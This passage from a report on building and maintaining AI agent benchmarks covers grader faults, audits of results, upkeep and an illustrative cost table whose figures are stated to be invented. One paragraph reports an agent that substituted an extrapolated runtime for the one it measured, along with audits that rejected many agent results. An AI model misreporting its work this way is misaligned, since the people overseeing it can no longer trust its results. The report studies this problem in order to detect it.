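An adapted project comes with tests and evaluation scripts that its developers wrote for another purpose. In about 60% of SWE-bench tasks, only one test changes from failing to passing when the fix is applied. If that test is too narrow or too loose, no other test of the fix can compensate. The median task also has 51 tests that check whether the rest of the program still works.

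Research projects can have faults that change the score without warning. The released code for one paper in *ReproBridge* loaded all 10,000 TinyImageNet validation images with the same label. A model's validation error was 8.898 with this fault and 2.288 after the repair, close to the paper's 2.303. A builder who kept the faulty loader would have graded every agent against mostly wrong answers. In another project, the learning rates in the paper and the code differed by a factor of ten, so a builder would have to decide which one defines the baseline.

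Reproducing the published number would have caught the labelling error, but it can't catch a fault that was already present in the original run. It also doesn't show that the grader will handle a new method, since the original scripts may have scored only the methods in the paper. Garikaparthi and colleagues consider reliable grading the main bottleneck in adding tasks to ResearchGym, even though they can start from existing evaluation scripts.

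A grader written from scratch fits the task exactly, but nobody has used it before, and there may be no outside result that would reveal a mistake. In *1GC-7RC*, for instance, the grader couldn't load some models that agents had trained successfully. Thorough checks can also take considerable effort to write. Cheng and colleagues' installation benchmark has 2,108 checks for its 54 repositories, an average of 39 each, and people wrote the specifications by hand.

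Either kind of grader may also have to check how an agent obtained its result. In *ReproBridge*, an auditing agent rejected 173 of the 869 matching results that Gemini 3.8 Flash produced from the original code in one round. One agent in the study measured 32.5 seconds but reported 206 seconds, an extrapolation to the full dataset. Both values fell within the accepted range, so the substitution was visible only in the records.

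Automated auditing reduces this work but doesn't replace human review. Two people checked 818 results and found 39 invalid ones. Codex, the main auditor, had flagged 31 of them, and Claude had flagged 24. Each had also rejected four valid results.

### Upkeep

A finished task can stop working even if nobody changes it. Packages disappear, download links break and new hardware needs newer software. In *ReproBridge*, one agent failed on six image-recognition results because it couldn't install a compatible set of libraries for an H100 GPU. The repaired version included installation instructions that worked, and a later agent ran all six without changing the code. Such instructions should save future maintainers from solving the same problem again.

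Builders can avoid some upkeep by choosing tasks that will stay repeatable. Edwards and colleagues required this of the reference solutions in RExBench, which counts against experiments that call a closed model, since its developer might withdraw it. But they also run submissions on their own infrastructure, which somebody has to operate for as long as the benchmark accepts entries.

Newly written code can be easier to maintain because the builder can keep it small and use few packages, though a training program still needs upkeep as its machine learning library and GPU drivers change. For a public repository, the larger recurring job may be replacing tasks that new models could have seen in training, which means finding, repairing and cleaning other repositories.

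Figures for yearly upkeep are hard to find. Wang, Meng and colleagues exclude maintenance from their break-even estimate and leave the full cost of building, checking and maintaining repaired projects to future work.

### Cost per year of use

A task that takes longer to build can still be cheaper if it remains usable for longer. A simple way to compare tasks is

cost per year of use = (build hours + yearly upkeep × years usable) / years usable.

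All the figures in this table are invented.

| Task | Build hours | Upkeep hours per year | Years usable | Hours per year of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted public repository | 40 | 20 | 1 | 60 |
| Private bespoke codebase | 120 | 10 | 3 | 50 |
| The same bespoke codebase, exposed after a year | 120 | 10 | 1 | 130 |

The bespoke task takes three times as long to build, but requires less work per year than the adapted task if it stays unseen for three years. If its files leak after one year, it requires more than twice as much work per year. With these figures, the two require the same work per year when the bespoke task lasts 2.4 years, since 120/2.4 + 10 = 60.

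The adapted task's lifetime matters as much. If it stayed usable for two years, it would average 40 hours of work per year of use, and the bespoke task would have to last four years to match it. An extension task with a private solution might last two years even though its repository is public.

Automation also changes the comparison. If agents halved the build time of both tasks, and the adapted task still lasted one year and the bespoke one three, the adapted task would take 40 hours of work a year and the bespoke one 30. But the two routes may not benefit equally, since the installation systems mainly help with adapted code.

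Even a task that is never exposed stops being useful if agents improve until nearly all of them get full marks. The best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, so three years is an optimistic lifetime for any task with a fixed maximum score. A bespoke task that agents master after a year takes the same 130 hours of work as one that leaks, even if its files are still secret. A builder can reduce that risk by leaving room to score above the reference solution, as in Anthropic's speed-up test.
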